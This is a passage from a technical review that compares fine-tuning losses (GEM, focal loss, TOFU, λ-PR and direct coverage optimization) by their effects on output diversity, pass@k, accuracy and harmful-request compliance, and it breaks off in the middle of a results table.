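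Qwen3-8B lost far more entropy than its accuracy required. Most of the loss came in the first few epochs (passes through the training data), before the model reached high accuracy. After it had learned to write out its reasoning first, it chose the same move almost every time, even when several were equally good. Some of the measured gap comes from the small samples. A model that chose at random among three optimal moves would have a true entropy of 1.58 bits, but its entropy computed from eight samples would average about 1.38. That bias is too small to explain why the model almost never varied its move.

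Sha and colleagues also changed the training data while keeping the positions and the number of examples the same. One dataset listed all the optimal moves in each position, and the other gave only the first one the solver returned. In the second dataset, a position with three optimal moves appeared three times with the same move each time. A model that matched this dataset perfectly would always play that move, so cross-entropy should produce the collapse.

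Training on all the optimal moves kept the models' diversity much closer to the maximum. The models that answered directly were often less accurate after this training, but those that reasoned first stayed competitive with models trained on single moves and gave more varied answers. Training used standard SFT on both datasets, so the difference came from the data. The loss may still contribute, because a different loss might have preserved some of the alternatives even when the data showed only one move.

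Raising the temperature did little to undo the narrowing. Before fine-tuning, raising it from 0.3 to 0.8 increased the entropy of whole games by 0.73. After fine-tuning on single moves, the same change added only 0.09. Once one move has almost all the probability, moderate changes in temperature barely affect the choice. If a move is 999 times as likely as its only rival at temperature 1, it is still about 200 times as likely at temperature 1.3.

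The study covers four small games and one main model, Qwen3-8B, which had already been post-trained. Reasoning also reduced the variety of moves without any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning wasn't the only cause. But the ceiling is clear evidence that a fine-tuned model can lose good alternatives as well as bad ones.

### Conflicting evidence from pass@k

Studies of mathematical reasoning usually use pass@k to detect a loss of diversity. *Assessing Diversity Collapse in Reasoning* (Dang, Baek and colleagues, 2025) found that pass@k deteriorates during SFT as pass@1 improves. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same pattern in four published models and found no consistent collapse.

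Three of those four models were trained with reinforcement learning, so they provide no direct evidence about SFT. The fourth, S1.1-7B, was trained by SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, SFT raised the model's pass@1 by 5.7 percentage points and its pass@10 by 13.5. On the 2025 AIME, pass@1 rose by 11.9 points and pass@10 by 10.4. On the AMC, an easier competition, the gains were 5.8 and 9.7 points.

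S1.1-7B shows that SFT can raise pass@k along with pass@1. But it was fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which may have already lost some diversity during instruction tuning. Training on the new reasoning data also enabled the model to solve problems it had previously failed, which can raise pass@k even if its solutions to familiar problems become more alike. And 10 attempts may be too few to reveal the loss of rare solutions.

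Hochlehnert and colleagues write that pass@k fell only where pass@1 also fell, but their own results for reinforcement learning include exceptions. DeepScaleR gained 6.1 points at pass@1 on the AMC problems and lost 1.7 at pass@10. II-Thought gained 2.5 points at pass@1 on the 2024 AIME and lost 3.6 at pass@10. The AIME set has only 30 problems and the AMC set 40, so each loss is about the size of a single problem, which is too small to establish a collapse or to rule one out.

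*What pass@k Cannot Measure* (Rath, Dandekar and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic objection to such tests. For a single problem, pass@k depends only on the probability that an attempt is correct. If two models each solve a problem half the time, their pass@k is identical for every k, even if one always uses the same method and the other uses five. Averaging over many problems doesn't reveal the difference in methods either.

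Rath and colleagues illustrated this by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on GSM8K problems with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores each answer against others to the same problem. Separately, they trained the same model on the same problems using SFT with cross-entropy on its own shortest correct answer. They ran each method three times with different random seeds and sampled 32 answers to each of 100 test problems.

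In every run, SFT increased diversity and GRPO reduced it. The average number of different final answers per problem rose by 0.56 with SFT and fell by 1.30 with GRPO, and token entropy and the entropy of the final answers changed in the same directions. Yet pass@8 was 0.910 for SFT and 0.914 for GRPO, and pass@32 was 0.972 for SFT and 0.969 for GRPO. Neither difference was distinguishable from chance.

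Accuracy explains part of the contrast. The GRPO model had a higher pass@1 than the SFT model (0.634 versus 0.571), so it had fewer wrong answers to add variety. When Rath and colleagues looked only at correct solutions, 51% of the three-word sequences were distinct after SFT and 44% after GRPO. That comparison used two of the three runs and measured variety in wording, not in solution method. It also has no figure for the model before training, so it doesn't show that SFT made correct solutions more varied. SFT slightly lowered pass@1, so some of the extra final answers may have been new mistakes.

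Even so, cross-entropy training again did not reduce the measured diversity in this experiment. The test was mild, with one pass through 1,500 problems and target answers that the model had written itself. The two methods also differ in more than their loss, because GRPO learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. The result is strong evidence that a model's answers can become less diverse while pass@k holds steady, but we can't infer much from it about how cross-entropy affects a base model trained on answers it didn't write.

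### Fine-tuning that brings diversity closer to the data

Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, dispute that SFT inherently tends to reduce diversity. They compare a model's diversity with that of the people whose answers it should reproduce, rather than with the model's own diversity before fine-tuning. By this standard, a model can be too varied as well as too repetitive.

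Skobelev and colleagues measure diversity with the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt are identical. For answers with probabilities p(i), it is Σ p(i)². If people answer "coffee" half the time and "tea" half the time, it is 0.5. A model that gives these answers probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a collision probability of 0.82. Dividing the model's figure by the people's gives a ratio of 1.64. A ratio of 1 means equal diversity, and a higher ratio means the model is less diverse than people. For longer answers, where exact matches are rare, they use average similarity instead.

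Researchers used plain cross-entropy to fine-tune four small instruction-tuned models, two from the Gemma family and two from Qwen, on responses to three large social surveys. Before fine-tuning, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, meaning their answers were less varied than the respondents'. With enough survey data, fine-tuning brought all four models close to 1 on all three surveys, so those three became more diverse.

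They repeated the experiment with human solutions to programming problems and compared the structure of the programs. Before fine-tuning, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models were more varied than the human programmers and others less. Fine-tuning moved the ratios towards 1 from both sides. The human solutions had all been accepted, whereas the models' programs only had to parse, so similar diversity doesn't imply similar quality.

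Skobelev and colleagues also explain why a small dataset can still cause narrowing. Imagine fine-tuning a model many times, each time on a new random sample of the same kind of data. If p is the true distribution of answers and b is the average error in the model's probabilities, then

average collision probability = Σ p² + variance + Σ b² + 2 Σ p b

where the variance measures how much the fitted probabilities differ from one run to the next. Suppose "coffee" and "tea" are equally common, but half the runs give probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 and the other half give 0.3 and 0.7. The average is exactly right, yet every one of these models has a collision probability of 0.58 instead of 0.5. The variance and the squared error can only make models more repetitive. The last term can have either sign, and it is negative when the model puts too little probability on the most common answers. A model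 that starts out too varied can therefore remain too varied when there isn't enough data to correct it.

These experiments had an advantage that ordinary instruction tuning often lacks, because their data included many people's answers to the same survey question and many solutions to the same programming problem. Skobelev and colleagues also stopped the survey training early, which limits memorization.

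Their theory also limits how far a model's diversity can be from the data's. The gap between the two collision probabilities is at most the square root of the forward KL divergence from the data to the model. This is a useful guarantee for a single token, where a divergence of 0.01 allows a gap of at most 0.1. But the divergence adds up over the tokens of a long answer. If the average excess loss is 0.002 per token, the total divergence for a 500-token answer is 1, and the bound then allows any gap.

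## Losses that ease off on confident tokens: GEM, focal loss and TOFU

Cross-entropy keeps raising the probability of a demonstrated token even when the model already predicts it well. Game-theoretic Entropy Maximization (GEM) and focal loss both weaken this effect. GEM changes how much each token contributes to the update, while focal loss shrinks the whole update. Tempered Focal loss (TOFU) combines both changes.

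### How GEM divides up the update

A cross-entropy step lowers the logit of each alternative token k by the learning rate times its probability, p(k). GEM replaces p(k) with q(k), where q is a second distribution over the vocabulary that controls which tokens lose logit and how much. (This q is unrelated to the target distribution that had the same letter earlier.)

Li and colleagues define q through a game with two players. The first player is the model, which minimises

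Σ_k q(k) ln p(k) − ln p(y)

This lowers the log-probability of tokens drawn from q and raises that of the demonstrated token y. The second player chooses q to maximise

Σ_k q(k) ln p(k) + β H(q)

The first term is largest when q concentrates on the model's favourite token. The entropy term, H(q), is largest when q spreads evenly, and β sets the balance between them. At the maximum, ln p(k) − β ln q(k) has the same value for every token, so q(k) is proportional to p(k)^(1/β). In other words,

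q = softmax(ln p / β)

which is the model's own distribution at temperature β. GEM therefore needs no second network.

At each training step, the software computes p at every position, raises each probability to the power 1/β, and rescales the results to get q. It holds q fixed while it computes the gradient of the model's loss. For Llama-3.1-8B, storing q takes about 2 GB, compared with more than 100 GB for the rest of training, and the speed is almost the same as with cross-entropy.

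The earlier tokens always come from the example answer. When Li and colleagues instead sampled whole answers from the model for the first term of the loss, the pretrained model often repeated itself endlessly, and training broke down after 80 steps.

The value of β determines how selective the update is:

- At β = 1, q equals p, and GEM is the same as cross-entropy.
- At β = 0, q puts all its probability on the model's top token. If that token is wrong, GEM moves logit from it to the demonstrated token and leaves the rest alone. If the top token is the demonstrated one, the two changes cancel and the update is zero, so training on that token stops once greedy decoding would produce it.

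Li and colleagues mostly use β = 0.7, which lies between these cases. In the earlier four-token example, GEM with this setting changes the logits by −0.46, −0.31, +0.83 and −0.06, while cross-entropy changes them by −0.4, −0.3, +0.8 and −0.1. GEM lowers the least likely token less than cross-entropy does but lowers the most likely alternative more, so it doesn't directly address the complaint that training on "coffee" suppresses "tea". If "tea" is the model's first choice, GEM initially pushes it down harder than cross-entropy does. GEM preserves good alternatives mainly by making smaller updates after the demonstrated token becomes the most likely.

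### GEM as cross-entropy at another temperature

Klypa and Cherednichenko proved in 2026 that GEM has the same gradient as a temperature-scaled version of cross-entropy. The proof takes only a few lines. Write 1[k = y] for a quantity that is 1 when k is the demonstrated token and 0 otherwise. With q held fixed, the derivative of Σ q ln p with respect to the logit z_k is q(k) − p(k). The derivative of −ln p(y) is p(k) − 1[k = y], as in ordinary cross-entropy. Adding the two cancels p(k):

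∂L_GEM/∂z_k = q(k) − 1[k = y]

Now divide all the logits by β before the softmax, which also produces q, and multiply the resulting cross-entropy by β:

−β ln q(y) = −z_y + β ln Σ_j exp(z_j/β)

The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to z_k is again q(k) − 1[k = y], so a developer can implement GEM by dividing the logits by β and multiplying the usual loss by β.

The proof covers the version of GEM described above. Li and colleagues' experiments used a variant that multiplies each transfer of logit by a further factor. That factor stays between 0.45 and 0.55 for logit differences of up to 20, so it roughly halves the update. The Adam optimiser, which they used, largely cancels out such a constant factor.

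Suppose the model is confident in the demonstrated token, giving it probability 0.9 and the other three tokens 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. At β = 0.7, the demonstrated token has probability 0.973 under q. GEM's push on its logit is therefore 0.027, compared with 0.10 for cross-entropy.

For any β above 0, GEM's push toward the demonstrated token shrinks but doesn't stop until p(y) reaches 1, because q(y) stays below 1 until then. With only one answer in the data, GEM's loss is therefore lowest at the same point as cross-entropy's. In the four-token example, ten steps leave the alternatives a total probability of 0.15 with GEM and 0.08 with cross-entropy. With enough further steps, GEM would also push that total toward 0. The stopping rule that Li and colleagues use to motivate GEM applies only at β = 0.

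If the data contain several answers to the same prompt, the two losses have different optima. GEM's gradient averages to zero when q matches the data, which leaves the model's distribution p flatter than the data. For example, if 60% of translators write "begin" and 40% write "start", GEM with β = 0.7 reaches its minimum when the model gives "begin" a probability of 0.57. Li and colleagues describe this solution as minimising reverse KL divergence with an entropy bonus.

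The equivalence also suggests a simpler description of GEM than the game. The developer sharpens the pretrained model by setting its temperature to 0.7, fine-tunes the sharpened model with cross-entropy, and then samples without the sharpening.

### GEM's results

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a set of prompts with answers written by other language models. The table compares GEM at β = 0.7 with cross-entropy. HumanEval tests programming, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and the chat scores are estimated win rates against GPT-4's answers. The last row is the average change from the pretrained model on six standard tests.

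| Measure | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean token entropy | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Chat, one answer | 24.5% | 24.9% |
| Chat, best of 32 answers | 47.3% | 50.4% |
| HumanEval, one attempt | 32.7% | 32.6% |
| HumanEval, pass@100 | 75.5% | 82.5% |
| GSM8K, greedy decoding | 49.7% | 51.3% |
| GSM8K, pass@16 | 88.8% | 91.1% |
| Six standard tests, change | −1.5 points | −0.3 points |

GEM nearly doubled the entropy without lowering the quality of single answers. On HumanEval, it solved seven percentage points more problems than cross-entropy in 100 attempts, and needed about half as many attempts to match it. Two common remedies for overfitting helped much less and did not noticeably change the entropy. Weight decay, which pulls the network's weights towards zero, reached 76.6% at pass@100, and adding noise to the input embeddings reached 75.6%.

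The programming result is stronger evidence than the chat result because unit tests check whether a program works, while the chat test uses a reward model's scores both to pick the best of 32 answers and to estimate the win rate. Still, the best-of-32 win rate changed with β as the theory predicts. It was 47.5% at β = 1, almost the same as for cross-entropy, and rose steadily to 50.4% at β = 0.7 before dipping to 50.1% at β = 0.6.

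In an independent comparison, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026, *Beyond Distribution Matching*) found that GEM performed worse than cross-entropy. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on UltraFeedback for one epoch, using the same data order and optimiser settings for every loss.

| Test | Pretrained model | Cross-entropy | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, pass@1 | 48.1% | 28.0% | 22.2% |
| MATH-500, pass@4 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 47.7% |
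| HumanEval+, pass@1 | 45.5% | 44.2% | 22.9% |
| HumanEval+, pass@4 | 71.6% | 69.6% | 46.3% |

These figures come from one training run, but two more runs with different random seeds gave similar averages. Over the three runs, the mean score on four programming measures was 55.7 for cross-entropy and 35.9 for GEM. On a broader set of twelve reasoning and knowledge measures, the mean scores were close, at 36.0 and 35.1.

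GEM did worse than cross-entropy at pass@4 as well as pass@1, so it didn't just trade accuracy for variety. It also lost more of the pretrained model's mathematical ability, which casts doubt on the claim that GEM generally reduces forgetting. The two studies used different models, training lengths and tests, so they don't show which of these differences explains the conflicting results. Wang and colleagues also propose their own loss, so they had less reason to tune GEM.

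### Raising the sampling temperature instead

If GEM amounts to cross-entropy with a temperature, a developer might get the same variety by training with cross-entropy and sampling at a higher temperature. A cross-entropy model sampled at temperature 1/β (about 1.43 for β = 0.7) would have the same probabilities as a GEM model sampled at temperature 1 if both losses reached their optimum on data with several answers.

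Klypa and Cherednichenko reply that fine-tuning is too short and noisy to reach that optimum, so the two methods end with different weights. The difference is clearest in contexts that fine-tuning barely affects, where the GEM model keeps roughly the pretrained probabilities, while a higher temperature flattens them.

Li and colleagues reply that raising the temperature gives a larger share of probability at every position to the tail, the thousands of tokens that each have very little probability. Many of these tokens are nonsense in any given context. GEM takes less probability from the tail during training but doesn't add to it when sampling.

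Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, give this argument a mathematical form. They measure precision, the share of a model's outputs that are plausible, and recall, the share of plausible outputs that the model covers. They prove that both have an upper limit at high temperatures, and that the limit is lower when fewer of the possible texts are acceptable. They estimate that in competitive programming, 0.03% of the vocabulary holds 90% of the next-token probability. A higher temperature therefore spreads probability to many wrong tokens and few right ones.

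They directly compared changing the loss with changing the temperature, using OLMo-1B fine-tuned to write short Python programs for mathematics problems. With cross-entropy, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.6 cut pass@1 from 42% to about 20% and pass@100 from 79% to about 67%. Another loss, which gives extra weight to unlikely tokens, reached 21% pass@1 and 71% pass@100 at temperature 1. At a similar pass@1, changing the loss therefore gave a slightly higher pass@100 than raising the temperature, but cross-entropy at temperature 1 scored higher than either on both measures.

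That test doesn't settle the question for GEM, because Li and colleagues sampled every model at a much lower temperature, 0.6, and only from the most probable tokens, which removes much of the tail. In the ideal case above, a GEM model at 0.6 behaves like a cross-entropy model at 0.6/0.7, or 0.86. Since Chen and colleagues found 0.8 best for sampling a hundred programs, the cross-entropy model's pass@100 on HumanEval might have been higher at 0.8 or 0.9.

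GEM seems to do more than raise the temperature. Sampling at a higher temperature usually produces fewer correct answers on the first attempt, but models trained with GEM did as well with one attempt as those trained with cross-entropy, on both chat and code. Raising the temperature also does little for a model that has almost stopped giving alternatives, as Sha and colleagues found with board games.

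However, a shared temperature can distort a comparison between losses. *Entropy Regularization* (2026) studies the opposite change, a training penalty that sharpens predictions, and notes that sampling a sharpened model at temperature 0.8 is similar to sampling the original at a lower temperature. Temperature can have a large effect on scores. The paper's cross-entropy baseline solved 49% of GSM8K problems with greedy decoding but only 38% when sampled at 0.8.

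This could explain part of GEM's poor results in the comparison by Wang and colleagues, who sampled programs at temperature 0.8. It is less convincing for mathematics, where they used 0.6, the same temperature as Li and colleagues. To test whether sharpness explained their own loss's advantage, Wang and colleagues rescaled the cross-entropy model's logits until its average entropy matched their own model's. This improved cross-entropy by only one point on MATH-500. They didn't run the same test for GEM, and Li and colleagues compared the losses at only one temperature. A fair test would sample each model at several temperatures and compare the best pass@100 for each loss.

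### Focal loss and TOFU

Focal loss leaves the temperature alone. With its factor of (1 − p)^γ, the loss on a demonstrated token of probability p is −(1 − p)^γ ln p, and the formula for a token's weight, −p f′(p), gives

g(p) = (1 − p)^γ − γ p (1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

With γ = 3, the weight is 1 as p approaches 0, peaks at about 1.29 when p is near 0.09, then falls to 0.38 at p = 0.5 and 0.004 at p = 0.9. Focal loss thus gives the most weight to tokens with low but not near-zero probability. Klypa and Cherednichenko tried it to keep the model from neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data.

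They designed TOFU to address both this neglect and the forgetting that GEM targets. The simplest combination would be to apply the focal formula to GEM's sharpened probabilities. But sharpening makes unlikely tokens look even less likely, which can give very hard tokens too much weight. TOFU instead calculates the focal weight from the ordinary probability p and holds it fixed:

L_TOFU = −g(p) β ln q(y)

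The gradient is then the GEM gradient multiplied by g(p). The table shows the push on the demonstrated token's logit in two cases, using the settings from Klypa and Cherednichenko's experiments. In the first case, the demonstrated token has probability 0.90 and the other three have 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02. In the second, the probabilities are the same, but the demonstrated token is the one with 0.05.

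| Loss | Demonstrated token at 0.90 | Demonstrated token at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.10 | 0.95 |
| GEM (β = 0.7) | 0.027 | 0.98 |
| Focal loss (γ = 3) | 0.0004 | 1.20 |
| TOFU (γ = 3, β = 0.8) | 0.0002 | 1.23 |

On a confident token, focal loss and TOFU almost stop pushing, while GEM stops only at β = 0. On an unlikely token, all three push a little harder than cross-entropy, which has itself been criticized for pushing too hard there. If the token is unlikely because the example contains a mistake, the model learns the mistake slightly faster than it would with cross-entropy.

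Verine and colleagues propose a more drastic loss, λ-PR, which ignores every token above a cutoff probability. For the token at position l in an answer of length L, the weight is

λ^((l−1)/L) × p / (γ + (1 − γ)p) if p ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise

This γ is separate from the γ in focal loss, and the cutoff δ depends on λ, γ and L. With one published setting, λ = 0.1 and γ = 0.00001, the cutoff for a 500-token answer is about 0.002. Training then has no direct effect on any token that the model already gives more than a 0.2% chance.

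On story prompts, λ-PR raised OLMo-1B's recall from 8.9 to 12.6 with almost no loss of precision. On Python problems, where Verine and colleagues define recall as pass@100 minus pass@1, λ-PR raised recall from 36.6 to 48.1, but only because pass@1 fell more than pass@100 did. Pass@1 fell from 42.0% to 6.4%, and pass@100 from 78.6% to 54.5%.

### Diversity and quality compared

Klypa and Cherednichenko compared all five losses on the same six models they used to measure the effect of cross-entropy. The table shows their results after fine-tuning on the Alpaca instructions, averaged over the six models. A lower Self-BLEU means more diversity. "Distinct answers" is the NoveltyBench count of different answers out of ten, and "utility" is that benchmark's combined score for novelty and quality.

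| Loss | Stories: Self-BLEU | Stories: quality (0–5) | Small prompts: Self-BLEU | Small prompts: quality (0–5) | Distinct answers | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 23.4 | 4.6 | 43.6 | 4.1 | 6.6 | 3.6 |
| Focal loss | 15.7 | 4.5 | 27.8 | 4.0 | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.4 | 25.9 | 4.0 | 8.0 | 3.8 |
| TOFU | 12.0 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 4.0 | 8.2 | 3.7 |
| λ-PR | 4.1 | 2.8 | 3.3 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 1.2 |

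Models trained with focal loss, GEM or TOFU gave much more varied answers than those trained with cross-entropy, and their average quality was at most 0.2 points lower. TOFU had the lowest Self-BLEU of the three for every model on both test sets. Its lead over GEM was clear on the small prompts but slight on the stories and NoveltyBench. λ-PR produced the most varied answers, but their quality was by far the lowest.

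Some of TOFU's extra variety is also of doubtful value. When asked ten times for a funny joke, Mistral-12B trained with cross-entropy told the same joke about a chicken at a séance four times and the same joke about atoms three times. When trained with TOFU, it repeated itself much less, but several of the new jokes made no sense, such as one in which firefighters fight because they have nine lives.

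These tests have the same weakness as the tests of GEM. GEM and TOFU are meant to produce flatter distributions, but Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled every model at temperature 1 and didn't include a cross-entropy model at a higher temperature. They also chose the settings for focal loss and TOFU by testing several values on Mistral-12B, but left GEM at its published setting of 0.7.

Because QLoRA compressed the original weights to 4 bits, they also repeated the test on an uncompressed Llama-3.1-8B. Without compression, Self-BLEU on small prompts rose from 44.5 to 52.7 for cross-entropy, from 25.9 to 33.6 for GEM, from 28.3 to 32.8 for focal loss and from 20.8 to 26.2 for TOFU, which means all four losses gave less varied answers. TOFU's answers were still the most varied, but GEM lost its small advantage over focal loss.

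The original tests limited each answer to 64 tokens. TOFU still gave the most diverse answers when the limit was raised to 512 for three of the models, and when UltraFeedback replaced Alpaca for all six.

### Mathematics, factual accuracy and safety

For mathematics, Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned three specialised models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 100,000 worked solutions. They drew 16 answers to each problem and measured coverage (pass@16) and the mean success rate per answer. The table gives averages over the three models, with coverage first.

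| Loss | MATH500 | Minerva | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 78.2 / 46.9 | 31.1 / 13.2 | 79.0 / 54.2 |
| GEM | 77.9 / 49.6 | 33.8 / 13.3 | 73.9 / 56.1 |
| TOFU | 79.7 / 45.7 | 37.1 / 12.5 | 82.5 / 48.7 |

TOFU solved the most problems within 16 attempts on all three tests but had the lowest success rate per attempt. The tradeoff was largest on GSM8K with Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, where the share of problems solved within 16 attempts rose from 81.7% with cross-entropy to 88.0% with TOFU, while the mean success rate fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. A developer who can check answers automatically might accept that, but a user who sees only one answer would be better off with GEM.

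GEM had the opposite effect on GSM8K, where its coverage was lower than cross-entropy's for all three models and its mean success was higher. The lower coverage conflicts with Li and colleagues' finding that GEM improved pass@16 on the same benchmark, although they trained their model on general instructions rather than mathematics.

Sampling temperature probably accounts for some of the conflict. Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled the cross-entropy models at 1.0 but the GEM and TOFU models at 0.3, because the GEM and TOFU results varied too much between runs at 1.0. A single wrong token can ruin a long solution, and an answer in the wrong format counted as a failure. Lower temperatures tend to make each answer more reliable and the answers more alike, as happened with GEM. TOFU's higher coverage is harder to explain this way, since a temperature of 0.3 should have reduced it.

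Factual accuracy barely changed with GEM or TOFU. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the six-model average was 69.7% for cross-entropy, 70.0% for GEM and 69.8% for TOFU. On MMLU, which covers academic and professional subjects, the figures were 57.1%, 57.2% and 56.8%. Focal loss scored about the same, while λ-PR lost seven or eight points on each test. Both tests use multiple-choice questions, answered here with greedy decoding, so they measure the accuracy of the model's first choice but not of its less likely answers.

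The safety tests measured how often models complied with harmful requests. Four of the six models complied with at least 86% of them regardless of the loss, so only Qwen-3-8B and Phi-4-14B, which already had safety training, could show much difference. On the Malicious Instruct test, Qwen's compliance rose from 54.4% to 61.9% with GEM and to 56.8% with TOFU. Phi-4's rose from 49.3% to 56.7% with GEM and to 52.4% with TOFU.

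Klypa and Cherednichenko conclude that TOFU doesn't make the safer models more vulnerable. They report small increases for both models on that test. On HarmBench, a second set of harmful requests, the rate fell by 2.7 points for Qwen and rose by 2.3 for Phi-4. With 100 requests in each set, changes of this size may be noise. GEM's increases of more than seven points on Malicious Instruct are less likely to be. If a model refuses most of the time but not always, flattening its distribution can make it comply more often.

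## A loss for repeated sampling: direct coverage optimization

In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) found that longer training with cross-entropy can make repeated sampling less successful, and they proposed Direct Coverage Optimization (DCO) in response. Like GEM, focal loss and TOFU, DCO weakens cross-entropy's push to raise probabilities that are already high, but it does so for whole answers rather than single tokens. How probable an answer must be before the push weakens depends on how many answers the developer plans to sample.

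### Longer training, fewer problems solved

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics, and tested it on 500 others. The training examples paired each problem with only its final answer, so the model learned to answer without writing out any reasoning. The table shows the share of test problems solved within a given number of attempts.

| Epochs | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 | pass@4,000 |
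|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% | 82.5% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% | 79.2% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% | 63.0% |

Each epoch improved the model's single-attempt accuracy, but after the fourth it solved far fewer problems in 256 attempts than after the first. Llama-3-70B showed the same pattern, with pass@256 falling from 68.8% to 44.2%.

Much of this success is guesswork, as the results on the 2024 AIME competition show. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would find the right one within 4,000 attempts 98% of the time. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate was 80.5% after one epoch and 35.8% after four. Its guesses clearly became less varied, but it didn't necessarily become worse at mathematics.

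### When a less confident model does better

On a single problem, pass@1 and pass@k rise and fall together, but their averages over several problems can move in opposite directions. Chen and colleagues compare two models on two problems. The first puts all its probability on a single answer to each problem and is right on only one of them, so it scores 50% however many attempts it gets. The second gives each correct answer a probability of 0.1, so it scores 10% with one attempt, overtakes the first model at seven and reaches 99% at about 44.

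They also prove upper and lower limits on how confident a model should be in its most likely answer to maximise pass@k. The proofs assume that answers the model gives higher probability are right more often. With one attempt, the model should put all its probability on its most likely answer. As the number of attempts grows, both limits fall. If a handful of candidates nearly always includes the right answer, the upper limit approaches the probability each candidate would have in an even split.

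Suppose a model has two candidate answers to every problem, and the first is right 75% of the time and the second 25%. To maximize the chance that at least one attempt is correct, the model should give the first candidate with probability 1 when it has one attempt, 0.75 with two, 0.59 with four and 0.52 with sixteen. A model that always gives the first candidate solves 75% of the problems however many attempts it has, while one that samples the two almost equally often solves nearly all of them in sixteen attempts.

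In the fine-tuned Llama, by contrast, the probability of the greedy answer rose with each epoch, although only a small share of the model's most confident answers were right. Easy training problems seem to have contributed. Chen and colleagues calculated how a training step on new problems of each difficulty level would affect test performance with 256 attempts. Early in the first epoch, problems at every level improved performance. Near the end of that epoch, the second-easiest level no longer helped, and the easiest made performance worse.

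### The loss and its gradient

Let p be the model's probability for the whole example answer, and N the number of samples the developer expects to draw. The chance that at least one sample matches the example is 1 − (1 − p)^N. DCO minimises minus the logarithm of that chance:

L_DCO = −ln(1 − (1 − p)^N)

Its derivative with respect to p is −N(1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N), while the derivative of cross-entropy, −ln p, is −1/p. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which DCO multiplies the cross-entropy gradient:

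F = N p (1 − p)^(N−1) / (1 − (1 − p)^N)

At N = 1 the factor is 1, and DCO is ordinary cross-entropy. The table gives its value for N = 256.

| Probability of the whole answer | Chance of appearing in 256 samples | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 23% | 0.88 |
| 0.0039 (1/256) | 63% | 0.58 |
| 0.01 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

The update shrinks from nearly the full cross-entropy update for an answer the model would rarely find to almost none for one it would almost certainly find. The factor is 0.58 at p = 1/N and about 0.03 at p = 5/N, although Chen and colleagues describe the gradient as negligible once p exceeds 1/N. Their software also replaces any example whose factor is below 0.3, to keep the training batches full. With N = 256, this excludes every answer with a probability above about 0.8%.

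Focal loss also gives less weight to confident cases, but it sets the weight separately for each token. The earlier three-token answer has token probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25, so the whole answer has a probability of 0.1. With N = 256, DCO gives all three tokens a weight near 0. Focal loss with γ = 3 still gives the last token a weight of about 1, as cross-entropy does.

For long answers, DCO hardly differs from cross-entropy. If an answer has a hundred tokens, each with probability 0.9, F is 0.997 even though the model is confident about every token. The loss therefore suits short answers, or tasks that can be split into short steps.

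### How much of the problem is the loss?

Chen and colleagues treat minimising cross-entropy as equivalent to maximising pass@1 on the training set. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an expansion that complicates this:

−ln p = (1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …

If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, (1 − p)^k is the chance that k attempts all fail. Cross-entropy is therefore a weighted sum of these probabilities over all k ≥ 1, with the most weight on small k. Expanding DCO in the same way gives (1 − p)^N + (1 − p)^(2N)/2 + …, which has no terms below the Nth power.

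In the two-problem example, the hedging model has the lower average cross-entropy. Its loss is 2.30 on each problem, while the certain model's loss is zero on one and infinite on the other. So the loss itself does not reward confident mistakes. A more likely cause of these mistakes is the difference between training and test problems. Over four epochs a model can memorise the training answers, so confidence lowers its loss on those problems, and it then carries that confidence over to test problems it gets wrong.

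That may not be the whole explanation, so stopping training when the loss on unseen examples stops improving might not prevent the damage. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through graphs, a task where the true distribution of answers is known. The models' KL divergence from that distribution kept falling during training, but their coverage of it sometimes got worse. Coverage is poor when a model makes many of the data's answers at least N times too rare. KL divergence averages over all answers, so improvements on common ones can hide declines on rare ones.

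The main theoretical result of *The Coverage Principle* is more favourable to cross-entropy. It shows that next-token prediction tends to produce good coverage, and that coverage can improve with less data than it takes to reduce the divergence. The theory assumes that the model can represent the true distribution, and its central results concern the best fit to the data or a single pass through it, not four passes over 12,000 answers.

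### Matching the training loss to the number of samples

On MATH, DCO with N = 256 kept the model's confidence in its greedy answers much lower than cross-entropy did. Pass@k was highest for models trained with N close to k, and models trained with a large N did poorly when they had only a few attempts. The cross-entropy model in this comparison had trained for four epochs, when its pass@256 was at its lowest, so some of DCO's advantage at large k might disappear against a model stopped after one epoch.

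In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) repeated the test with another model, Mistral-7B-Instruct. They trained all their models on MATH answers with cross-entropy for two epochs, then continued with different losses.

| Loss | pass@1 | pass@4 | pass@16 | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
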